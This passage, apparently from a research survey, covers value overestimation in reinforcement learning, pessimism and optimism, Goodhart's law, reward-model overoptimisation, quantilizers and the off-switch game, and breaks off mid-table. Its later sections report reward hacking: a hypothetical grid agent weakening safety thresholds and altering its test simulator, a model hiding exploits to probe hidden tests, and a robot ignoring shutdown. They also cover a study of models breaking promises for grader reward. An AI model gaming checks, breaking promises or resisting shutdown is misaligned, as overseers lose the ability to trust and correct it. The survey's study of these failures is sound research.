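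Van Hasselt compared ordinary Q-learning with double Q-learning on roulette, using a discount factor of 0.95. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or stop playing and earn nothing. After 100,000 updates of each action, ordinary Q-learning's estimates for every bet were between $22.63 and $22.67, while double Q-learning's estimates came close to the correct values much sooner.

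The error lasted so long partly because Q-learning gave the nth update a weight of 1/n. With this weighting and a discount of 0.95, an early overestimate shared by all the bets shrinks by only about 44% between the first update and the 100,000th. With weights that fell more slowly, Q-learning still valued the bets at about $9.60.

Double Q-learning can underestimate instead. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 11, and each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. Table A ranks the worse action first in one case out of four, when its estimate is 12 and the other's is 9. Table B's estimate for the action chosen by table A therefore averages 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 11 = 10.75, while the highest estimate in a single table averages 11.75. The true maximum is 11. The shortfall of 0.25 is the expected regret from choosing by table A, so double Q-learning's estimate is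 correct, on average, for the actions that table A chooses.

An agent can make better decisions without having more accurate value estimates. In van Hasselt's other test, a small maze with very noisy rewards, double Q-learning found much better routes than Q-learning, although its estimates for the starting state were about as wrong.

Van Hasselt and his colleagues adapted the method to DQN in 2015. DQN already kept an older copy of its network to stabilise training, so Double DQN used the current network to choose the action and the older copy to evaluate it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this reduced overestimation by a factor of three to five across 49 games.

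Double DQN evaluates a network's choices with an older copy of the same network, which shares many of its errors. In *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) instead trained two sets of estimates that evaluated each other's choices, as in the original Double Q-learning. Across 57 Atari games, this method overestimated less than Double DQN and played better overall.

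### Taking the lower of two estimates

In robotics, actions such as the force on a joint vary continuously, so an agent can't compare them all. Researchers usually train one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their values. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found that Double DQN's method hardly helped in this setup, because the actor changes so slowly that the current and older critics remain nearly identical. They instead trained two critics and used the lower of the two estimates in each training target.

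Using the lower of two critics' estimates deliberately risks underestimation. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal standard deviations, the lower estimate of a fixed action averages 0.56 standard deviations below the true value. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this far better than overestimation, because the actor avoids actions with low estimates and so does not spread their errors to other states. But an agent that avoids an action may not discover that it underestimated the action's value, so underestimates can last longer.

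Later work found cases where taking the minimum of the critics' estimates is too cautious. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) trained agents against an opponent that disturbs them. The disturbances make the critics disagree more, so the minimum persistently underestimates the true value. The paper keeps the minimum but adds a penalty for disagreement between the critics.

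Pessimism may sometimes be unnecessary. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024) cites a finding from the same year that layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, can prevent overestimation without pessimism. However, *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that critics still overfit and become unstable when they learn from stored experience.

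The original problem is larger for teams of agents, because the maximum is taken over every combination of their actions. Ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million combinations. The bias grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. *QSIM* (2026) derives an upper bound on the bias proportional to the square root of the number of agents, so quadrupling the number of agents doubles the bound.

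### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from existing records, such as a hospital's, and cannot try actions during training. Developers use it where experiments would be dangerous or expensive. It is the hardest case for value estimates, because training takes the maximum estimated value over a set of actions that includes some nobody took, and the agent cannot try those actions to check the estimates.

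Suppose ten treatments are all worth 10 in some state, and doctors used one of them thousands of times but never tried the others. If the network's estimates for the nine untried treatments have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3, the highest estimate averages about 14.5. An agent that could act would try that treatment, get 10, and lower its estimate. An offline agent cannot test that estimate, so it uses the 14.5 to value earlier states and prefers actions that lead to this one. More records of the same kind would not help, because they would cover only the treatment whose estimate is already accurate.

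### Pessimism

A pessimistic agent subtracts a margin from each estimate and chooses the action with the highest lower bound. Suppose every estimate is within its margin of the truth. The chosen action is then worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of the best action, which is at most two margins below that action's true value. So

regret ≤ 2 × (margin of the best action)

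For a plug-in optimiser, the corresponding limit is the best action's error margin plus the chosen action's. Because of the optimiser's curse, it tends to choose actions with large margins. The limit for a pessimistic agent does not depend on how uncertain the bad actions are.

For example, suppose a common treatment has an estimate of 10 and a margin of 1, and a rare one has an estimate of 14 and a margin of 8. Their lower bounds are 9 and 6, so a pessimistic agent chooses the common treatment. If the rare treatment is worth 6, the agent avoids a loss of between 3 and 5. But if it is worth 22, the agent gives up between 11 and 13 by being cautious.

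Thrun and Schwartz had already suggested in 1993 that programs should predict low values where data are sparse. Modern methods do this in several ways:

- **Penalising uncertainty.** The agent trains several models and subtracts a penalty where they disagree. Some methods instead stop simulating a plan when the disagreement becomes too large.
- **Conservative Q-learning.** This method, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds to the training loss a multiple of log(sum of exp Q(s, a) over all actions) − Q(s, recorded action). If the recorded action has an estimate of 10 and an untried one 13, this term pushes the first up and the second down. It requires no measure of uncertainty, but a large multiple makes the agent simply imitate the records, because the term is smallest when the recorded action has by far the highest value.
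- **Staying near the data.** The agent pays a penalty for actions unlike those in the records. *B3C* (2025) combines this with a cap on the value used in each target, based on the highest total reward in the dataset. The cap stops runaway values but cannot correct overestimates below it.

Too large a penalty can reverse the ranking of two actions even when the original estimates ranked them correctly, as *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. If a familiar action is worth 10 and a less familiar one 12, a penalty of 3 on the second makes the agent choose the first. If the agent is still exploring, the penalty also keeps it from trying the second action, which would have reduced its uncertainty.

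### When a fixed dataset is enough

Theorists measure coverage by comparing how often a policy would take an action in a state with how often that combination appears in the data. If the policy would produce a combination 20% of the time and it makes up 1% of the data, the ratio is 20. All-policy coverage means that this ratio has a limit for every possible policy, and single-policy coverage requires a limit for only one. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, collects results on when a reasonable amount of data is sure to be enough. These are some of them:

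| What the value model can represent | What the data cover | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The value of every policy | All policies, with no condition on how the data were collected | No |
| The value of every policy | All policies, in complete sequences of actions | Yes |
| The result of every update (Bellman completeness) | All policies | Yes |
| Everything, because rewards and transitions are linear in known features | One good policy, in complete sequences | Yes |
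| The value of one policy | That policy, in complete sequences | No |

The first row is surprising because good coverage and a model that can represent the true function are enough for ordinary prediction. They are not enough here because the agent learns from its own estimates, so errors accumulate. A more flexible model does not always help. Bellman completeness requires the model to be able to represent the result of updating any function it contains, so adding a function can violate this requirement if the model can't represent that function's update.

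All-policy coverage is rarely realistic. In Go, as Che notes, some policy could reach almost any position, so the data would have to include nearly all of them. The fourth row is therefore the most useful, because it requires the records to cover only one good policy. Pessimism makes such results possible by keeping the agent away from actions that the data do not cover. But if the records cover only mediocre treatment, the agent is not guaranteed to do much better.

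### Optimism during exploration

An agent that can act and observe the results has good reason to do the opposite. Under "optimism in the face of uncertainty", it adds the margin to each estimate and chooses the action with the highest upper bound. By the same reasoning as before,

regret ≤ 2 × (margin of the chosen action)

Trying that action reduces its margin. In the example with the two treatments, the upper bounds are 11 and 22, so an optimistic agent tries the rare treatment. If it is worth 22, the agent has found the better treatment. If it is worth 6, the agent loses at most 5 on each trial until the upper bound falls below 11. An offline agent never gets this correction, so optimism would lead it to repeat the same mistake.

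Q-learning's overestimates can persist after many updates, so they are not a useful form of optimism. An exploration bonus shrinks as the agent repeats an action, but Q-learning still overvalued the bets in van Hasselt's roulette game after 100,000 updates each. Van Hasselt and colleagues call this overoptimism "in the face of apparent certainty".

### An audit of learned risk estimates

Both pessimism and optimism need margins that reflect the real uncertainty. In distributional reinforcement learning, a network predicts the range of possible total rewards for each action, and some users treat the spread of that range as a measure of risk. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) tested whether the spread measures risk.

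Prasad trained 33 agents with three distributional methods on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. He looked for states where the network predicted a risk trade-off between the two actions it rated highest, meaning that the bad outcomes were less bad for one action and the good outcomes were better for the other. He then restarted the game from saved copies of each state and played it out 2,000 times with each action.

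In the 2% of states with the largest predicted trade-offs, 40% to 95% of the predictions were provably false, depending on the game and method. After correcting for the number of tests, no trade-off could be confirmed in any of the 1,617 MinAtar states checked. In a fifth of the top-ranked *Breakout* states for one method, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 continuations gave the same result, yet the network predicted a choice between risks.

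False predictions were concentrated among the largest ones partly because small predictions are hard to disprove. To account for this, Prasad randomly shuffled one method's predictions among the states. After shuffling, 81% of the largest predictions were false, compared with 79% before, so the network was no better than chance at locating risk. Selecting the largest predictions mostly selected the largest errors, which Prasad compares to the winner's curse.

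The test could detect real risks. It confirmed 97% of the predictions in a simple game where the agent repeatedly chose between a safe reward and a coin toss with the same average. The networks can therefore learn risk when it is large and visible.

One method of using the predictions to choose the safer action found it 81% of the time in *Breakout*, compared with 44% for choosing by average value alone. In *Seaquest*, the method found it 34% of the time, compared with 63% for average value. Prasad found no way to tell from the network alone whether the method would help. Averaging five networks reduced the number of false predictions but left most of the largest ones false. Rescaling the predictions made them pass the test only by shrinking them until they no longer indicated any risk.

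The audit concerns randomness in the game, but a pessimistic offline agent needs a measure of how far its estimates may be from the truth. The audit still gives a reason not to use the spread as that measure, because networks trained the same way on the same game predicted their largest trade-offs in different states.

### Errors in learned world models

A world model is a network that predicts how the environment will respond to an agent's actions. The agent can train on sequences of events that the model predicts, but may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Developers often measure uncertainty by how spread out the model's predictions are, or by how much the predictions of several models differ. Neither measure shows whether the training data included anything similar. A model trained on a place and an action separately may confidently predict the result of taking that action in that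 place, even though its training data never included the combination.

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, tested this by opening a sealed room in a maze after training. They scored each measure of uncertainty by how often it was higher for a view of the new room than for a familiar view, so 50% is chance. The spread of the predictions scored between 31% and 75% across four world models, and was below chance for three. For one model, disagreement between separately trained copies scored 21%. The new room had familiar walls, so the models tended to be more confident there than in places they knew.

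In the paper's own method, the network outputs an amount of evidence S for each prediction, which gives a "doubt" of 2/(2 + S). An S of 198 gives a doubt of 1%, and an S of 2 gives 50%. A penalty during training pushes S down unless observed events keep it up. This measure scored between 77% and 96% in the maze.

The agent also multiplies its trust in successive steps, because each imagined step starts from the result of the last. Ten steps with a trust of 0.95 each give a combined trust of about 0.60. As trust falls, the agent relies less on the imagined rewards and more on its critic. Wen and colleagues prove that this limits the effect of the model's errors, but they assume that the critic is right. When comparing plans, the agent instead multiplies future rewards by the trust. This is cautious only if the rewards are positive, because it also makes the penalties of an unfamiliar plan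 look smaller.

In one demonstration, an agent entered a dead end that the researchers had repainted after training. It reached its goal in 190 steps when it used uncertainty as a signal to turn back, compared with 362 steps when it did not. This was a single pair of runs, so it illustrates the method but does not show how much it usually helps.

### Using another robot's value estimates

Gomez Andreu, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Leave It Better Than Found*, studied a case in which one robot optimises another's learned value function. A leader robot moves things around, and a follower robot then has to work with the result. The follower shares its value function so that the leader can choose an arrangement that suits the follower.

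The leader may consider arrangements the follower never saw in training. A filter therefore measures how far each arrangement is from the follower's training examples and reduces the weight on its value accordingly. Very unfamiliar arrangements count as no better than the worst results on record. These are the follower's success rates in simulation:

| Task | Leader ignores the follower | Uses its values unfiltered | Uses them with the filter |
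|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 99% | 58% | 100% |
| Warehouse, follower cannot use the central area | 50% | 33% | 90% |
| Warehouse, central area new to the follower | 85% | 74% | 98% |
| Pushing an obstacle out of the way | 46% | 85% | 84% |
| Positioning a robot arm | 33% | 94% | 81% |

In the warehouse, using unfiltered values worked worse than using none. The follower had learned to collect objects from particular areas, but its value function also gave high values to places where it could not collect anything, and the leader put objects there. With the robot arm, the values happened to remain useful outside the training examples, so the filter discarded useful information and lowered the success rate from 94% to 81%. The filter measures only how unfamiliar an arrangement is, so it cannot detect whether the value estimate is wrong.

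## Optimising a misspecified objective

An agent can predict the results of its actions accurately and still choose badly if it has the wrong objective. In French colonial Hanoi, the authorities wanted fewer rats, so they paid a bounty for rat tails. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts that rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats, which could then breed and supply more tails. Counting the tails more carefully would not have helped. The number of tails was a proxy objective, something measurable that people optimise in place of what they want.

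### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants of Goodhart's law in 2018. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Regressional Goodhart is the same effect as the optimizer's curse, and shrinkage corrects the resulting overestimate.

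In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes that optimisation reaches. For example, longer answers may be better up to a page and worse after that. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate, because the relationship can change sharply without warning.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both. For example, well-informed people may write longer answers, but padding an answer does not make its author better informed. In adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately manipulates the proxy, as the rat catchers did.

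### Picking the best of n samples

Developers of language models often use best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers to a prompt and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. Suppose a model can give three answers:

| Answer | Base probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

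The proxy correctly ranks A above B, but it ranks C, the worst answer, slightly above both. The program picks C if any of the n samples is C, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It picks B only if every sample is B, which has probability 0.49ⁿ, and otherwise picks A. These probabilities follow from an exact formula that *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses for any finite list of outputs.

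| n | Chance of A | Chance of C | Average proxy score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 86% | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 82% | 18% | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 30 | 55% | 45% | 0.629 | 0.673 |
| 100 | 13% | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

At first, selection mostly replaces B with A, and quality rises. After n = 4 it mostly replaces A with C, and quality falls. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score will see steady improvement. Checking the base model's answers may not expose the problem either, because someone who read 20 random answers would have a two-in-three chance of never seeing C.

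The same thing can happen when developers optimise a prompt. Wahi describes a production system in which an edited prompt raised the pass rate on one of a judge's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

### Reward models

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the standard method, which treats the chance that people prefer answer y to answer z as

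1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

where r is the reward model's score. A difference of 1 means that about 73% of people would prefer y. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers then train the language model to maximise

average score − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's answers differ from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. The reward model may have learned from people's preferences to reward an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, which a language model can produce more easily than better answers. Automatic checks have gaps too. A program that checks only the final answer to a mathematical problem rewards a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning.

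Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first measured how far developers could optimise a reward model before quality fell. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of those labels, and optimised language models against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

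best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the results, and this β is not the price of moving. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n when ties are negligible. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and is back to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

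Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other.

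Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall, because expected quality would then follow the shrinkage formula and keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, as the optimised answers became increasingly unlike those in the training data. One remedy is to collect new comparisons on the optimised answers and retrain the reward model. By their formula, splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds adds βd log k to the gain, if the constants do not change between rounds.

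*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for quality. Neither study measured how far the judgements it used as a standard differ from what people want.

### How much optimisation the data can support

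Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, asked how the limit on optimisation should depend on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the qualities of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of the responses relevant. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no policy can improve average quality by more than

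σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The KL budget limits the gain because finding better responses requires moving away from the base policy. Picking the best of n responses produces a KL divergence of roughly log n from that policy, and the highest of n normal draws is about σ√(2 log n) above the mean when n is large. The data limit the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the agent has no information to distinguish the others. It can therefore do no better than pick the best of the roughly 2pM relevant responses that were compared.

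Aouad and colleagues also constructed a set of comparisons and a proxy that achieve the same rate of growth as the bound, so the bound is not merely pessimistic. They conclude that the KL budget should be about log(pM). A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. By this rule, doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising the budget by log 2, or 0.69, which in best-of-n means roughly doubling n. Data have strongly diminishing returns. If p is 1, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the ceiling by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

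They tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts, sampled 600 responses to each, and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each to select among up to 8,192 responses to 128 new prompts. These are the shares of variation in the peak gold score that different formulas explained for the smallest proxy:

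| Peak gain grows in proportion to | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The results clearly rule out the last two formulas but barely distinguish between the first two. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M when the labels had no noise. When the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The evidence for strongly diminishing returns is therefore better than the evidence for the square root.

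The rule also has limited practical use because nobody knows p for a real set of prompts. Developers can use the formula to adjust a budget as data accumulate, but not to choose the starting budget. The researchers found each peak by consulting the gold model, which real developers do not have. Developers can roughly approximate this by asking people to rate answers at several levels of optimisation and stopping where the ratings peak.

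The formula also levels off, whereas Gao's curves fall. In the theoretical construction, the proxy for each response is its expected quality given the comparisons, as in the Bayesian correction. Exceeding the budget with such a proxy brings no benefit but is guaranteed to do no harm, whereas an ordinary reward model has no such guarantee.

### Errors that do no harm

A proxy can be badly wrong without causing any decline in quality. Wahi gives the case of a bias shared by every answer, which does not change which answer best-of-n selects. The same is true of any error that leaves the ranking unchanged. If C's proxy score in the example were 0.40 instead of 0.64, average quality would rise steadily towards 0.9, even though any match between a score and the true quality would still be a coincidence.

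Optimisation with a KL penalty behaves similarly. The best policy multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(λ × proxy score), where λ is 1 divided by the weight on the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. As λ increases, average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and proxy score under the current policy. If quality and proxy score rank all answers the same way, this covariance cannot be negative. In the example, it is positive while B is common and turns negative once the policy chooses mainly between A and C.

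When actions have uncertain results, an agent can choose badly even if its proxy ranks every outcome correctly. Suppose three outcomes are truly worth 0, 5 and 10, and a proxy scores them 0, 1 and 10. A gamble with a 20% chance of the best outcome and an 80% chance of the worst has an expected proxy score of 2, while the middle outcome scores 1. An agent that trusts the proxy takes the gamble, which has a true expected value of 2, over a certain outcome worth 5.

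### Catastrophic outcomes

Most recorded cases of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by exploiting flaws in its objective, did little damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that this would change with much more capable agents. They imagine a coding agent that manages an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent raises the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so its code still passes. Both changes improve its score and make a disastrous blackout more likely.

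Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the performance of two agents. The first knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes, so it is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot with random controls that falls over. The second understands the world perfectly but pursues a random goal, so it may rearrange everything people care about.

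They then calculate how much information about the designer's wishes an objective must contain to keep a perfect optimiser above that threshold. The number of bits is at least

(1/a) × D(T ‖ v)

Here, a is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. T is the threshold and v is slightly above the average result of pursuing a random goal. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses that come up heads with probabilities T and v. The factor 1/a appears because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible, so the objective must identify many safe ones.

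If T is 0.5, v is 0.01 and a is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which a designer could easily supply. With the same T and v, the minimum reaches a terabyte only if a is as small as about one in 3.4 trillion. Marklund and colleagues believe that the values in practice are more extreme. A single outcome for the coding agent is a complete history of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify. The objective might have to cover millions or billions of these histories.

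The main dispute is whether preferences generalise. The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but someone who objects to a blackout in one city will object to a blackout in another. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that have the same value, where *a* is now the chance of reaching a group. They argue that *a* stays small if the outcomes in each group are either all possible or all impossible. That condition seems unlikely to hold for broad groups. If a capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in a large safe group, *a* would be close to 1 and the minimum would be only a few bits.

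The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the objective in advance and that the agent optimises it perfectly. Marklund and colleagues suggest relaxing the first assumption by letting the agent keep learning from the designer's feedback, and the second by limiting how strongly it optimises. They prove that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some degree of optimisation does better than acting with no information, but the proof does not specify what that degree is.

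### KL limits

A KL limit guarantees something if the proxy's errors are bounded. Suppose the error, which is the proxy score minus the true quality, always lies in a range of width W. Wahi shows that a policy with a KL divergence of K from the base can change the average error by at most

W × √(K/2)

In the example with three answers, the errors range from −0.28 to 0.24, so W is 0.52. At n = 4 the actual KL divergence is about 0.47, so the average error can change by at most 0.25. A rise of more than 0.25 in the proxy score would therefore have guaranteed an improvement in quality. Quality did improve, but the score rose by only 0.06, so the limit did not guarantee it.

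KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, but not whether it moved in a dangerous direction. In one of Wahi's calculations, the proxy's largest error is on an answer that the base model already gives half the time. In that case, optimisation reduces quality from the start, so no KL limit above zero helps. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early. At any KL divergence, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

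A KL limit can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more likely than under a normal distribution. Suppose the chance that the proxy overrates an answer by more than t is 1/t² for any t above 1. The chance of an error above a million is then one in a trillion. A policy that produces such answers 0.1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, has a KL divergence from it of only 0.02. Its average proxy score rises by about 1,000 or more, while the quality of the other 99.9% of its answers is unchanged. With normally distributed errors, the same KL divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

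When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, an optimiser with a limit on KL divergence will seek out those errors, because nothing else raises the score as much for so little divergence. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso called this "catastrophic Goodhart" in 2024. They tested some existing reward models and found no sign of heavy-tailed errors, so the problem may not affect current practice. If true quality is bounded, a small KL divergence still prevents large losses, but the optimisation may produce no benefit.

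In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising a proxy too much is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the proxy's error distribution determines which form applies.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximisers. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions that people trust, such as one that imitates human behaviour. It ranks the actions by proxy score and samples at random from the top fraction q. In the example, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks C 4% of the time and A 96% of the time, for an average quality of 0.88. With q = 0.02, it always picks C.

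A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Its expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, for any cost that cannot be negative, even one nobody has identified in advance. Taylor proved that no policy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected proxy score. A satisficer, which accepts any option above a set level, has no such protection, because it may always choose the same harmful option.

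The guarantee also holds for heavy-tailed errors, because a quantilizer uses only the ranking of the scores. With q = 1%, answers with a base chance of one in a trillion have at most a one in ten billion chance of being chosen. Best-of-n selection has a similar limit, with n in place of 1/q, because it can only choose from the n samples. Raising n weakens the guarantee, just as lowering q does.

A quantilizer's safety guarantee depends on the base distribution. If one in a million actions drawn from that distribution causes a $1 billion accident, the expected cost is $1,000 per action, and a quantilizer with q = 1% could raise that to $100,000. Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. An agent that samples from the top half at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence about a million times as likely as it is under the base distribution. To avoid this, the agent would have to apply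 the rule once to complete plans, which are much harder to rank. The limit that keeps harmful actions unlikely also applies to brilliant ones, so a quantilizer will rarely find a solution that the base distribution almost never produces.

### Pessimistic ensembles

Developers can also train several reward models and use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. Offline reinforcement learning applies the same pessimism to learned value functions. If three reward models score option A at 0.62, 0.60 and 0.61, and option C at 0.64, 0.45 and 0.50, either method picks A.

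The lowest score in an ensemble may still be too high. If each of three models overrates a certain kind of bad answer 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three overrate only one such answer in 8,000. But an optimiser that tries many thousands of these answers will still find one. If the models were trained on the same data, they may all overrate long answers, in which case their agreement provides little protection. Studies by Thomas Coste and colleagues and by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce overoptimisation, but according to the second study's title, they do not eliminate reward hacking. Wahi recommends testing whether the other judges also overrate an answer that exploits one of them.

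### Treating the objective as evidence

The remedies so far accept the stated objective and limit what the agent does with it. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which the agent treats the stated objective as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that the designer chose an objective that would lead to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. For a possible intended objective w, the probability that the designer would state s is proportional to

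exp(b × value, according to w, of the behaviour that s produces in those situations)

where b represents how reliably the designer chooses well. The agent combines this with a prior to estimate what the designer wanted.

Suppose a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt, and gives it an objective that does not mention lava. Any penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in the tests, so its absence from the objective is no evidence that lava is safe. The robot must therefore rely on its prior. If the prior makes penalties of 0 and 10 equally likely, the expected penalty is 5, and the robot should not cross lava to gain 3. If the prior gives a penalty of 10 only a 10% chance, and 0 otherwise, the expected penalty is 1, and the robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their agent plan cautiously instead of maximising expected reward. In small simulated worlds,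 it avoided the hazards that the designer had overlooked.

The method needs a realistic account of how designers choose objectives and which situations they considered. The robot must also recognise lava as something new. If its sensors and model classify lava as a kind of dirt, the robot will not be uncertain about it and so will not be cautious. A very cautious robot, however, will avoid everything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have welcomed.

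Uncertainty about the objective can also give an agent a reason to let people stop it. In the off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or let a person decide. The person knows the action's value to them, u, but the robot does not. Acting is worth the average of u, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, they allow the action only when u is positive, so deferring is worth the average of max(u, 0), which is never less than either alternative.

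Suppose u is either 10 or −20. The value of each choice depends on how confident the robot is and how often the person makes a mistake:

| Robot's belief that u is 10 | Act | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a person who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

The robot should defer even to a fallible person when it is 70% confident, but at 99% it expects to do better by ignoring that person. Ignoring the person is sensible if the 99% is justified. If the robot is 99% confident when the correct probability is 70%, it acts and gets 1.0 on average, instead of the 5.7 it would get by deferring.

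The argument that a robot uncertain about its objective will defer to a person depends on the robot having a correct prior over objectives and a correct model of the person's mistakes. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a robot with errors in either can ignore an instruction to shut down. If its prior gives the true objective zero probability, it will never come to believe that objective, however much people protest. Developers who could not specify the right objective must still specify the right uncertainty about it, and they may have no better way to check that. A shutdown mechanism that works whatever the robot believes avoids this problem, but its safety does not come from the robot's uncertainty.

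### Models that pursue what their grader rewards

Gao and colleagues did not think their models were capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail once models were. By 2026, models often reasoned about how a grader, the automatic process that scores their work, would judge them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models' beliefs about how they will be judged affect what they do. The study also cites a test by the evaluator METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests.

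A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to please its developers behave the same way when the grader and developers prefer the same thing. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about those preferences. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards one behaviour and the developers want the opposite, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy does what it thinks the grader rewards, the model is reward-seeking. Stating the preferences in a prompt would work less well, because a model may recognise the test.

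The researchers applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it could not finish the work without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

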